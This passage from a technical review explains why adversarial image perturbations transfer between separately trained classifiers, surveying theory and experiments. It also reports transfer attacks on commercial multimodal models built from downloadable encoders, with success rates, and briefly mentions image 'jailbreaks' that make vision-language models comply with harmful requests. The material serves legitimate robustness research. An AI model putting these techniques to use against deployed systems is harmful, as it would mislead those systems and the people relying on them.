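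The 64% figure is best read as an upper estimate for an attacker who can try many altered versions of a picture. Under the stricter rule, each picture had 60 or 80 versions, and one success was enough. If 60 attempts each had an independent 2% chance, at least one would succeed 70% of the time. A real attacker couldn't count on reaching 64%, because they would also need a way to find out which version worked. The 7% and 20% averages apply to an attacker who picks one source at random and tries once.

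The study also shows that a source works better when it shares certain properties with the receiving detector. The table gives the increase in transfer for each shared property, with the other measured properties held fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner with transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
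| Training images | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |

The most important property depends on the attack, so hiding the architecture while using a public pretrained network may give little protection. However, the researchers trained each detector configuration only once, and their results may not apply to networks with many classes.

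*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) argues that no organisation can test its network against every possible source network. It proposes using at least one source that responds to images much as the tested network does and at least one that responds quite differently. The paper reports no new experiments, but Mamede's results support testing with varied sources, since different sources fooled the detectors on different pictures.

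### Larger models and commercial systems

Many current systems combine an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features, with a language model that answers questions about the picture. Attackers can't see the weights of commercial systems, but they can download similar encoders, such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. They then alter a picture so that its features resemble those of a chosen target picture.

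Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, studied how targeted transfer improves with the number of source networks. They started with image classifiers, using up to 64 sources and a budget of 8, and found that the success rate roughly follows

success rate = α log T + C

where T is the number of sources. Each doubling of T adds the same number of points. If eight sources gave 40% and 16 gave 50%, then 32 would give about 60%. The formula must eventually fail because no rate can exceed 100%. It also held only with methods that deal with conflicts between the sources. When the researchers simply averaged many networks' gradients, the gradients largely cancelled out and the attack stalled. The common weakness attack, which did poorly with four sources in Wang's benchmark, avoided this.

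The researchers then used 12 CLIP encoders as sources and asked commercial systems to describe the altered pictures. With a budget of 8, GPT-4o's description mentioned a cat for 58% of the pictures perturbed towards "cat", and a car for 22% of those perturbed towards "car". With a budget of 16, the rates rose to 99% and 52%, but people usually notice changes of that size when they see the original alongside. A description could count as a success even if it also mentioned the original object.

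In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems, using five encoders as sources and a budget of 16. Their attack matches features of the whole picture and of groups of patches while randomly varying brightness and colour. Each system described the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o judged whether the descriptions had the same subject. The table gives success rates over 1,000 pairs of pictures.

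| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 55.7% to 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

The judge seems to have produced few false successes, since one older attack scored only 0.1% on average under the same procedure. The newer GPT and Claude models were somewhat harder to fool than their predecessors, but the newer Gemini model was not. The attack succeeded about as often on the 72-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL (82.3% of pairs) as on the 7-billion-parameter version (82.1%), possibly because most of the extra parameters are in the language model.

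Jia and colleagues also tested simple defences on six commercial systems, using only 100 pairs. Saving the pictures as JPEG files lowered the attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and smoothing them with a median filter lowered it to 60.5%. Those 100 pairs were probably easier than average, because the same undefended systems gave a rate of 75.0% on all 1,000 pairs, and two competing attacks also scored about 10 points higher on the smaller set.

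Success on commercial systems still depends on the method. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports weaker direct transfer to these systems, which it attributes to a larger gap between the source and receiving models, and it uses several source models and random input changes to improve the results. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. These selected examples don't give a success rate, but they show that such perturbations can survive the image processing in products people use.

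## Why two separately trained networks fail on the same image

CaffeNet and VGG-F started from different random weights and ended up with different internal features, so it isn't obvious why a perturbation computed from one network's weights would work on the other. One explanation for the transfer is that the networks turn pixels into labels in much the same way despite their different features.

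### The same function in different internal codes

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proved that different internal features are no obstacle to transfer if two networks compute the same function. They wrote a network's score as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the list of H features that the network extracts from image x, and w is the list of weights that turns these features into a score. A second network holds the same information in another code. Its features are Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and its weights are Qᵀw. The two changes cancel for every input, including a perturbed image x + v:

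(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x + v)) = w · φ(x + v)

Any change to the pixels therefore shifts both networks' scores by the same amount. If an attacker instead adds a change δ directly to the features, the first network's score shifts by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. These shifts are equal only if δ and Qδ have the same component along w.

For example, suppose the first network has features (5, 2) and weights (1, 0), which give a score of 5. The second stores the same features in reverse order, as (2, 5), with weights (0, 1), and its score is also 5. A pixel change that lowers the 5 to 1 in both networks reduces both scores to 1. Adding (−4, 0) directly to each network's features reduces the first network's score to 1 but leaves the second's at 5.

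If Q is a random rotation, a change to the features is as likely to raise the second network's score as to lower it. The average size of this shift is about √(2/(πH)) times the shift in the first network's score, where H is the number of features. With 4,096 features, as in each of CaffeNet's last two hidden layers, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta's group tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds, each about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10. They computed a single perturbation to move 20 images from one class into another chosen class, using one to seven of the networks as sources. When they added it to the pixels, it worked on the other networks about as often as on the sources, or slightly less often. Perturbations computed for an internal layer also worked on the sources, but much less often on the other networks. Of these, the ones for layer 1 transferred best,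 perhaps because the networks' features have not diverged much by that layer.

The perturbation limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was about 64 on the 0–255 scale, so the test provides little evidence about perturbations that are hard to see.

The theorem also assumes much of what needs explaining. It requires the networks to agree on perturbed images, which two networks can fail to do even if they agree on ordinary photographs. Real networks don't compute identical functions, since the small perturbations in Liu's tests fooled their source network every time but other networks at most 16% of the time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. Their proof does show that comparing internal features alone can't establish whether adversarial examples will transfer.

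They use the same distinction to explain why other researchers failed to transfer image "jailbreaks" between vision-language models. These images make a model comply with harmful requests. In the models studied, an adapter translates image features into the language model's internal representation. Because adapters differ between models, an altered image may act like a change to internal features. This explanation can't hold for every such system or kind of attack, because Jia's altered images misled commercial systems more than half the time.

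### Counting the directions that two networks share

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many independent perturbations work on the same image. The gradient is the most efficient direction, but other directions at an angle to it also raise the loss, only more slowly. Let g be the gradient, ε the maximum length of a perturbation and γ the rise in loss needed to change the label. The researchers looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations rᵢ as possible that satisfy

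‖rᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε and rᵢ · g ≥ γ

If the loss is linear with gradient g, an attacker who needs to raise it by γ with an L2 budget of ε would use a fraction α = γ / (ε‖g‖₂) of that budget by moving straight along the gradient. The maximum number of mutually orthogonal directions that work is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of input dimensions if that is smaller. If α is a fifth, there can be 25 such directions, each about 78 degrees from the gradient (a cosine of 0.2). A perturbation can therefore work even if it is far from parallel to the gradient, provided the budget is large enough.

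The researchers tried several values of γ, kept the one that gave the most perturbations that worked on the source network, and tested those perturbations on a second network. The table gives averages per image for two pairs of MNIST networks.

| | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the receiver | 24.87 | 2.24 |
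| Random mixtures of directions that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures of directions that fool the receiver | 89% | 63% |

The paper's figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from its pair of fully connected networks. CaffeNet and VGG-F are convolutional, and the paper's convolutional pair shared only about two. The perturbations were also large, since a length of 5 on these images is a root-mean-square change of about 46 on the 0–255 scale. By the formula, halving the length would leave only a quarter as many directions on the source network.

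Moosavi-Dezfooli's group had found that CaffeNet's boundaries near different photographs share directions, but they did not compare these directions with VGG-F's.

### How close the boundaries are

Tramèr's group also measured how far apart two classifiers' decision boundaries are. They moved in a straight line from a test input in steps of 0.05 and recorded the distance at which each classifier's label changed. The difference between the two distances is the gap between the boundaries in that direction. They did this in an adversarial direction, toward the nearest test input of another class, and toward a random input with another label. The classifiers were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, trained on MNIST or Android malware data.

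For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the two models' decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the boundary. For two ordinary neural networks on MNIST, the source's boundary was 1.64 away in the adversarial direction and the average gap was 0.32, so an attacker would typically have to go about 20% past the source's boundary to cross the other network's too. With an adversarially trained receiver, the gap rose to 0.63, or about 38% past the source's boundary. The main exception was the support vector machine as a source, which had much larger gaps in adversarial directions. The researchers suspect that this came from how they set up its multi-class training.

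Liu and colleagues saw something similar on ImageNet when they mapped the labels that five networks gave around the anemone fish photograph. The borders of the correctly labelled regions lined up well across the networks, but only VGG-16's region had a small hole where the label was wrong. A perturbation that ends in such a hole fools only its source network, which may partly explain why small perturbations rarely transfer. Larger perturbations along VGG-16's gradient eventually fooled ResNet-152 on every test image, but some images needed a root-mean-square change of about 81.

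### Where shared mistakes come from, and a case without them

Some perturbations transfer without any source network. Tramèr's group shifted images of handwritten 3s and 7s along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. People could still read the digits, although some had a faint "ghost" of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. The shift depends only on the data, so all three classifiers had learned to use the same simple difference between the classes, though the convolutional network relied on it least.

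The researchers then changed the data so that transfer failed. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A quadratic classifier can use this difference by multiplying the two values and checking whether the product is negative, but a linear classifier can't, because neither pixel is informative by itself.

Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two classifiers. Afterwards, the usual gradient step still easily fooled the linear classifier, and a change to the central pixels that reversed the clue easily fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation worked on the other classifier. Fooling both required combining the two perturbations. Two accurate classifiers trained on the same images can therefore both be easy to fool without adversarial examples transferring between them, if they rely on different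 clues. The example is artificial, and the researchers left open whether this happens with any real dataset.

### Gradients that look perpendicular

Goodfellow's group argued that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights also aligns with another's. Liu's group disputed this for ImageNet. For each pair of their five networks, they measured the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients and averaged it over their test images. The ten averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, and the group described the gradients as almost perpendicular.

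A cosine of 0.04 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular, but it is well above chance in 150,528 dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, which here is about 0.0026. Liu's averages are roughly 4 to 16 times that level.

Real gradients aren't spread evenly over all directions, so the cosine between two unrelated gradients could be somewhat larger than 0.0026 for a single image. But unrelated gradients would have negative cosines as often as positive ones, and these would largely cancel in an average over many images. All ten of Liu's averages were positive. The gradients are therefore weakly aligned, and Goodfellow's explanation may be partly right.

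Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much a weak alignment is worth. If the loss is linear and the attacker moves a distance ε along the source network's gradient, the receiving network's loss rises by

Δℓ = ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂ · cos θ

where ∇ℓ is the receiving network's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. With direct access to the receiving network, cos θ would be 1. With a cosine of 0.02, the perturbation must be 50 times as long to have the same effect.

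DeepFool's average perturbation for CaffeNet had a root-mean-square change of about 0.35 on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation along another network's gradient would need to be about 50 times larger, or about 17, and one in a random direction about 388 times larger, or about 135. These estimates are good only to an order of magnitude, because they combine CaffeNet's boundary distance with other networks' cosines. They are consistent with Liu's results, in which perturbations of about 23.5 along the source network's gradient made the other networks mislabel 75% to 93% of images, far more than random noise of the same size did. Perturbations this large can therefore transfer between networks whose gradients are not nearly parallel.

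Two gradients can also have a larger part in common than their low cosine suggests. Suppose each gradient, scaled to length 1, consists of a part of length 0.2 that all networks share and a private part that is perpendicular to everything else. The cosine between any two gradients is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but each has a cosine of 0.2 with the shared direction. Averaging the gradients of four networks shrinks the private part but not the shared part, so the average has a cosine of about 0.076 with a fifth network's gradient, nearly double the 0.04 from a single network. This simple model could explain why perturbations computed on several networks transfer better, though nobody has shown that real gradients divide this neatly.

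### Gradient size, complexity and smoothness

VGG-16's universal perturbation worked much better on VGG-F than VGG-F's did on VGG-16. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a target network with a larger gradient is easier to fool, whichever network the perturbation was computed on. The angle between the two networks' gradients can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both directions.

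Demontis's group also considered how irregular the source network's loss is. If the loss has many peaks that depend on the particular training images, a perturbation may raise it toward a peak that no other network has. They trained simpler and more complex versions of several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 digits for the sources and a separate 5,900 for the receivers. The simpler versions had smaller gradients, which made them harder to fool, and perturbations made on them typically transferred better. The researchers warn against comparing complexity across different kinds of classifier, so this result doesn't imply that CaffeNet would be a better source than the deeper VGG-16.

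Alignment and irregularity can also change separately during training. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that gradient similarity correlated positively with transfer success for every pair of networks tested. But in many cases the similarity stayed about the same after transfer peaked, so something else must have made examples from later versions of the source network transfer less well.

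Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, proposed smoothness as the other factor. They measured how sharply the loss curves, using the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels. When curvature is low, the gradient at the original image still predicts how the loss changes farther from that image. The paper used smoothness and gradient similarity to explain why a network adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget is a better source than an ordinary network, while one trained with a large budget is not. As the training budget increased, curvature fell steeply and then levelled off, but similarity to other networks' gradients kept falling. Transfer improved while the gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of similarity, and then got worse.

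Their tests also show how much the training method matters when the architecture and original photographs stay the same. They trained ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and used projected gradient descent with a budget of 8. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that succeeded on two other networks.

| Training of the source network | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
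| Ordinary | 28.7% | 42.7% |
| CutMix, strongest setting (pastes patches from other photographs) | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Label smoothing, strongest setting (trains towards less certain labels) | 9.1% | 10.2% |
| Adversarial training | 52.1% | 68.7% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (favours weights that tolerate small changes) | 58.7% | 72.8% |
| The same, with a penalty on sensitivity to pixel changes | 76.6% | 93.6% |

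### Architecture against training data

Sharing an architecture doesn't guarantee transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. With a budget of 4, perturbations from the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of images, though even a direct attack succeeded on only 32.2%. Perturbations from the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one on just 5.6% of images, although a direct attack succeeded every time.

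Networks with different architectures can share weaknesses if they were trained in similar ways. In the same study, perturbations made on a normally trained ResNet-50 fooled three other normally trained architectures on 2.8% of images on average. Among four adversarially trained architectures, the average was 5.8%, even though these networks are much harder to fool. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also mapped which pixels each network was sensitive to. The maps of adversarially trained networks concentrated on meaningful parts of the image and tended to be similar, while those of normally trained networks were noisy and matched poorly.

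At a budget of 16, perturbations from an adversarially trained transformer fooled four ordinary networks on 78.5% of images. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 architectures, likewise found that perturbations from adversarially trained networks transfer much better. These perturbations can change what people see, so at larger budgets some of their success may come from damage to the picture's content rather than from weaknesses the networks share.

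Szegedy's test on MNIST and the deepfake detectors of Mamede and colleagues showed that shared training data can matter as much as architecture. But overlapping training images were not always enough for strong transfer. Some detectors learned from all four kinds of manipulated picture and others from only one. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, transfer between the two groups was 24% to 34% for three of the kinds but only 13% to 14% for edited faces. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared architecture gives detectors similar boundaries near an image, while shared data leads them to similar features, but they did not measure gradients or features to check this.

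### What this suggests about CaffeNet and VGG-F

CaffeNet and VGG-F have similar layers, learned from the same photographs and used much the same training settings. Any of these could explain why they fail on the same images. The experiments that Moosavi-Dezfooli's group and Mopuri and Garg ran with CaffeNet's universal perturbation allow a rough comparison:

| Receiving network | Layers compared with CaffeNet's | Training images | Labels changed |
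|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | similar | same | 74.0% |
| AlexNet trained on scenes | nearly identical | different | about 63% |
| VGG-16 | much deeper | same | 39.9% |

Shared training images alone can't explain the high fooling rate on VGG-F, because VGG-16 learned from the same images and was fooled less often. The perturbation also fooled the scene network, which has a similar architecture but different training images, more often than it fooled VGG-16. This suggests that architecture matters more than training images, but the comparison includes only one network of each kind. VGG-16 is also harder to fool in general, and the scene network's rate is only roughly comparable with the other two.

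A factorial experiment could separate the causes. Researchers would split ImageNet's training images into two halves with the same classes and train CaffeNet, VGG-F and VGG-16 on each half, with identical settings and several random seeds. VGG-16 is needed because CaffeNet and VGG-F are too similar to show the effect of a substantial change in architecture. Five seeds would produce 30 networks and 870 ordered pairs. For each pair, the researchers would measure transfer at a fixed perturbation size, the angle between the two networks' gradients, and the receiving network's sensitivity to random noise.

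Transfer should fall between networks of the same design trained on different halves of the training set if the particular images matter, and between networks of different designs trained on the same half if architecture matters. Both halves would still contain the same kind of photograph, so testing whether transfer depends on the general character of the data would require a third training set with the same classes, drawn from another collection. Repeating part of the experiment with different training settings would show how much of the similarity between CaffeNet and VGG-F comes from the settings they share.

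## What the failures show about learned image features

CaffeNet and VGG-F were trained on the same photographs, so they may have learned the same patterns, including some that people never notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such patterns are a direct cause of adversarial examples and help explain why the examples transfer. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier can learn to rely on a faint texture as readily as on ears or a tail if the texture predicts "cat" equally well.

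### Useful features that a small perturbation can reverse

Ilyas's group treats a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, two quantities describe a feature:

usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ minimum over v of y · f(x + v) ]

E is the average over images, and v can be any perturbation within the budget. Usefulness measures how well the feature agrees with the label on ordinary images. Robust usefulness, a term from Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), measures the agreement that remains after the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature is non-robust if its robust usefulness is negative, which means an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong class on average.

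Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 on ordinary images and matches the label on 90% of them. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a perturbation can shift it by at most 0.3, its robust usefulness is 0.5. A second feature matches the label on 95% of images, so its usefulness is 0.9, but a perturbation can shift it by 2, which makes its robust usefulness −1.1. Ordinary training favours the second feature because it predicts the label better, even though it is easier to reverse. For a linear feature w·x, the largest shift is ε‖w‖₁ when each pixel can change by at most ε, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow's group. Ilyas's account is compatible with that argument and adds that the attacker is reversing a feature that really does predict the label.

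To test this, the researchers trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Perturb each training image slightly so that this network gives it a chosen target label.
3. Replace the image's correct label with the target label.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version they chose each target label at random, so the visible content no longer predicted the label. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every cat as a deer. A network that learned only the visible content would call ordinary cats "deer" and get almost every test image wrong. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet merges some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad groups.

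| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must have contained information that also helps to classify ordinary images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

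The fixed rule gives stronger evidence because random targets allow visible features to leak into the new labels. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A perturbation can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but pushing each image towards its new label restores a little of it. Under the fixed rule, a cat relabelled as a dog still has a value of 0.9, which points to "cat", so this kind of leakage can't explain the 43.7%.

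Eric Wallace proposed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) that the new network instead learns by distillation, copying the old one from its answers. Engstrom's group replied that the new network can't be copying weights, because the experiment also works between different architectures. They had proposed that it copies features, and copying features would not produce good accuracy on ordinary images unless those features were useful.

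Ilyas and colleagues linked the result to transfer by training five architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images. Shared non-robust features would produce this pattern. But five architectures is a small sample, and those most like ResNet-50 might both learn more from its perturbations and be easier to fool for some other reason.

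### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a network can also have weaknesses of its own. He trained ten more ResNet-18s alongside the network f under attack and looked for a perturbation that minimised

L(f, x + v, t) + (1/10) · (L(f₁, x + v, y) + … + L(f₁₀, x + v, y))

The first term pushes f towards the target label t, while the other terms keep the ten other networks on the correct label y. A perturbation that reversed a feature that all the networks share would increase those other terms, so the search favours faults that only f has. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8.

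| | Projected gradient descent | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Target label on the source network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Target label on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Correct labels after training on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Labels following the fixed rule after that training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A new network trained on the examples that didn't transfer learned nothing about the original labels. Its accuracy was 2.5%, which is below chance, because it learned the visible content and attached the wrong label to it, as the last row shows. This weakens the simplest form of the distillation explanation, because the old network labeled both sets of images, but training on only one of them enabled the new network to classify ordinary images.

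Nakkiran also built a classification problem whose data, he argues, contain no non-robust features. Each image is nearly all black or nearly all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. With pixel values centred on −1 and +1, a simple linear classifier would withstand changes of up to 0.9. When a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

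Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant to rule out such faults. They claimed that adversarial examples will remain even after researchers fix the faults, as long as networks rely on useful features that an attacker can reverse. They added that Nakkiran's examples fit the trend across the five architectures, since the examples did not transfer and a new network could not learn from them.

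Their reply also claimed that networks trained under the fixed rule learn the non-robust features in preference to the visible ones. This claim is less secure, because the result depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment using projected gradient descent with an ℓ2 budget, 33.2% of labels were correct and 27.3% followed the rule, which supports the claim. With an ℓ∞ budget the order was reversed, with 23.7% correct and 40.4% following the rule.

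Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. He notes that for any robust feature, one can construct another function that agrees with it on all real images but changes sharply very close to them, so every dataset has non-robust features by this definition. Goh raised the related problem that adding a useless but fragile signal to a robust feature can make the sum count as useful and non-robust. In that case, however, relabelling would teach a network the wrong association, and the fixed-rule experiment shows that real perturbations do more than reverse a useless signal.

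### Small perturbations exploit more private faults

Crawford's group measured how often an ordinary attack uses shared features and how often it uses faults peculiar to one network. For every successful adversarial example, they compared the outputs of four other networks on the original and perturbed images. These networks had the same architecture and training data as the source but different random seeds. To get a score, they divided the change in output by the usual difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation affects the other networks about as much as a real change of class, and a score near 0 means it hardly affects them.

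The table gives the share of adversarial examples with a score below 0.10 for three ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights tolerant of small changes.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not listed |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not listed |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
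| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | not listed | not listed | 24.5% |
| 32 | not listed | not listed | 3.5% |

On the ordinary network, most successful perturbations with a budget of 1 exploited faults specific to that network, but almost none with a budget of 8 did. This helps explain why very small perturbations rarely transfer. It may also explain why sharpness-aware minimisation makes a network a better source of transferable perturbations, since an attacker finds fewer of these faults to exploit.

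The score alone can't prove that shared features cause transfer, because it measures transfer to the four other networks. Two further tests give more independent support. When Crawford's group repeated the relabelling experiment with perturbations that hardly transferred, accuracy fell to 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule. They also applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to images perturbed with a budget of 16. Images made with projected gradient descent kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the poorly transferring ones returned to their original label.

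For CaffeNet and VGG-F, a perturbation budget of 10 is large enough that features the networks share probably matter more than flaws specific to either one. This is an extrapolation from Crawford's networks, which were identical in design and had only ten classes to tell apart.

### Universal perturbations as the dominant signal

A universal perturbation has to work on thousands of different photographs, so it can't depend much on the details of any one of them. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, tested whether it acts as a feature in its own right. They gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and compared the three lists of 1,000 logits using the Pearson correlation:

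r = cov(A, B) / (σ_A · σ_B)

Here cov is the covariance of two lists of logits and σ is the standard deviation of each list. The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. If the logits for the sum correlate more strongly with those for the perturbation than with those for the image, the perturbation dominates the image.

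The researchers first checked the method on pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In one example, the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with a photograph labeled "wood rabbit" and 0.19 with the other photograph, and VGG-19 labeled the sum "wood rabbit". Among 1,000 pairs, 445 sums received the label of one of their two photographs. In 96% of these cases, it was the label of the photograph with the higher correlation.

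Zhang's group added a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" to a photograph. The logits for the combined image correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the photograph. With random noise in place of the perturbation, the logits still correlated strongly with those for the photograph (r = 0.91 at a moderate noise level). The group therefore describes the universal perturbation as the feature and the photograph as noise. The perturbation was less dominant when it had no particular target.

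If photographs act only as background noise, an attacker should be able to compute a targeted universal perturbation on unrelated pictures. The group tested this and got results comparable to those of methods that use the original training images.

For perturbations made for a single image, however, the logits for the perturbation alone barely correlated with those for the adversarial example. The adversarial example's logits stayed closer to those for the photograph, even though the label had changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a perturbation forms a feature only in combination with its image, for instance by strengthening an existing texture. That would reconcile their result with Ilyas's experiment, in which the new network learned only from whole perturbed images. The test compares only the final logits, so it can't show which part of the image the perturbation combines with.

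### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Ilyas's account attributes the weakness to patterns in the data, while *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to how a network stores what it has learned. The paper starts from the idea that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with d activations can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Storing more than d features, which researchers call superposition, therefore forces some directions to overlap.

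Let vⱼ be the direction of feature j, scaled to length 1, and aⱼ the strength with which an image activates it. The layer's activations are h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and reading off feature j gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the feature's real strength. The sum is interference from other features, each weighted by its overlap with feature j.

The linear argument about pixels also applies to a network's internal features. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with "wheel" by 0.1 or −0.1. An ordinary image might activate four of them at strength 1, which would typically produce interference of about 0.1 × √4 = 0.2. An attacker could instead change all 100 by 0.1 each, choosing the signs so that every contribution is positive. The interference would then be 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a fully active wheel feature would produce. With random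 signs, it would typically be about 0.1.

Stevinson's group tested the idea on small synthetic networks. Each input listed amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence. The network had to compress the input into fewer activations than there were classes and then recover the label. If W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions for the original and target classes, the best perturbation of a given ℓ2 length is proportional to

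Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The perturbations found by projected gradient descent had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with zero for random directions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the main synthetic networks were linear, so the formula gives the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and a gradient attack ought to find something close to it. It is more informative that networks with as many activations as classes learned perpendicular directions, and that none of 1,000 attacks on them succeeded.

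The group then changed which kinds of evidence tended to occur together and measured transfer between networks with different random seeds. Features that often occur together tend to be arranged so that they interfere less, so stronger correlations in the data allow fewer arrangements.

| Correlations in the training data | Arrangement of features across seeds | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | varied widely | 5% |
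| Between pairs of classes | partly fixed | 33% |
| Among all classes | nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% |

This suggests how CaffeNet and VGG-F could develop similar weaknesses from different starting weights. If the photographs largely determine which features overlap, both networks should end up with similar interference. However, the rise from 5% to 98% comes from the synthetic networks, not from image classifiers.

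The researchers trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. When the layer had only two activations for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.89. With ten activations the correlation was 0.16, so overlap in the last layer explained very little. Narrowing the layer also reduced accuracy, from 89.3% with ten activations to 58.7% with two.

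CaffeNet and VGG-F have 4,096 activations before their 1,000 class scores, so their class directions could all be perpendicular. But a network may not use all the dimensions available to it. When Stevinson's group left out the narrow layer but penalised large weights more heavily, the activations varied in fewer independent directions (6 instead of 29), and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Earlier layers may also hold many more features than the class scores reveal. The experiments didn't include CaffeNet or VGG-F, so how much superposition matters in those networks is unknown.

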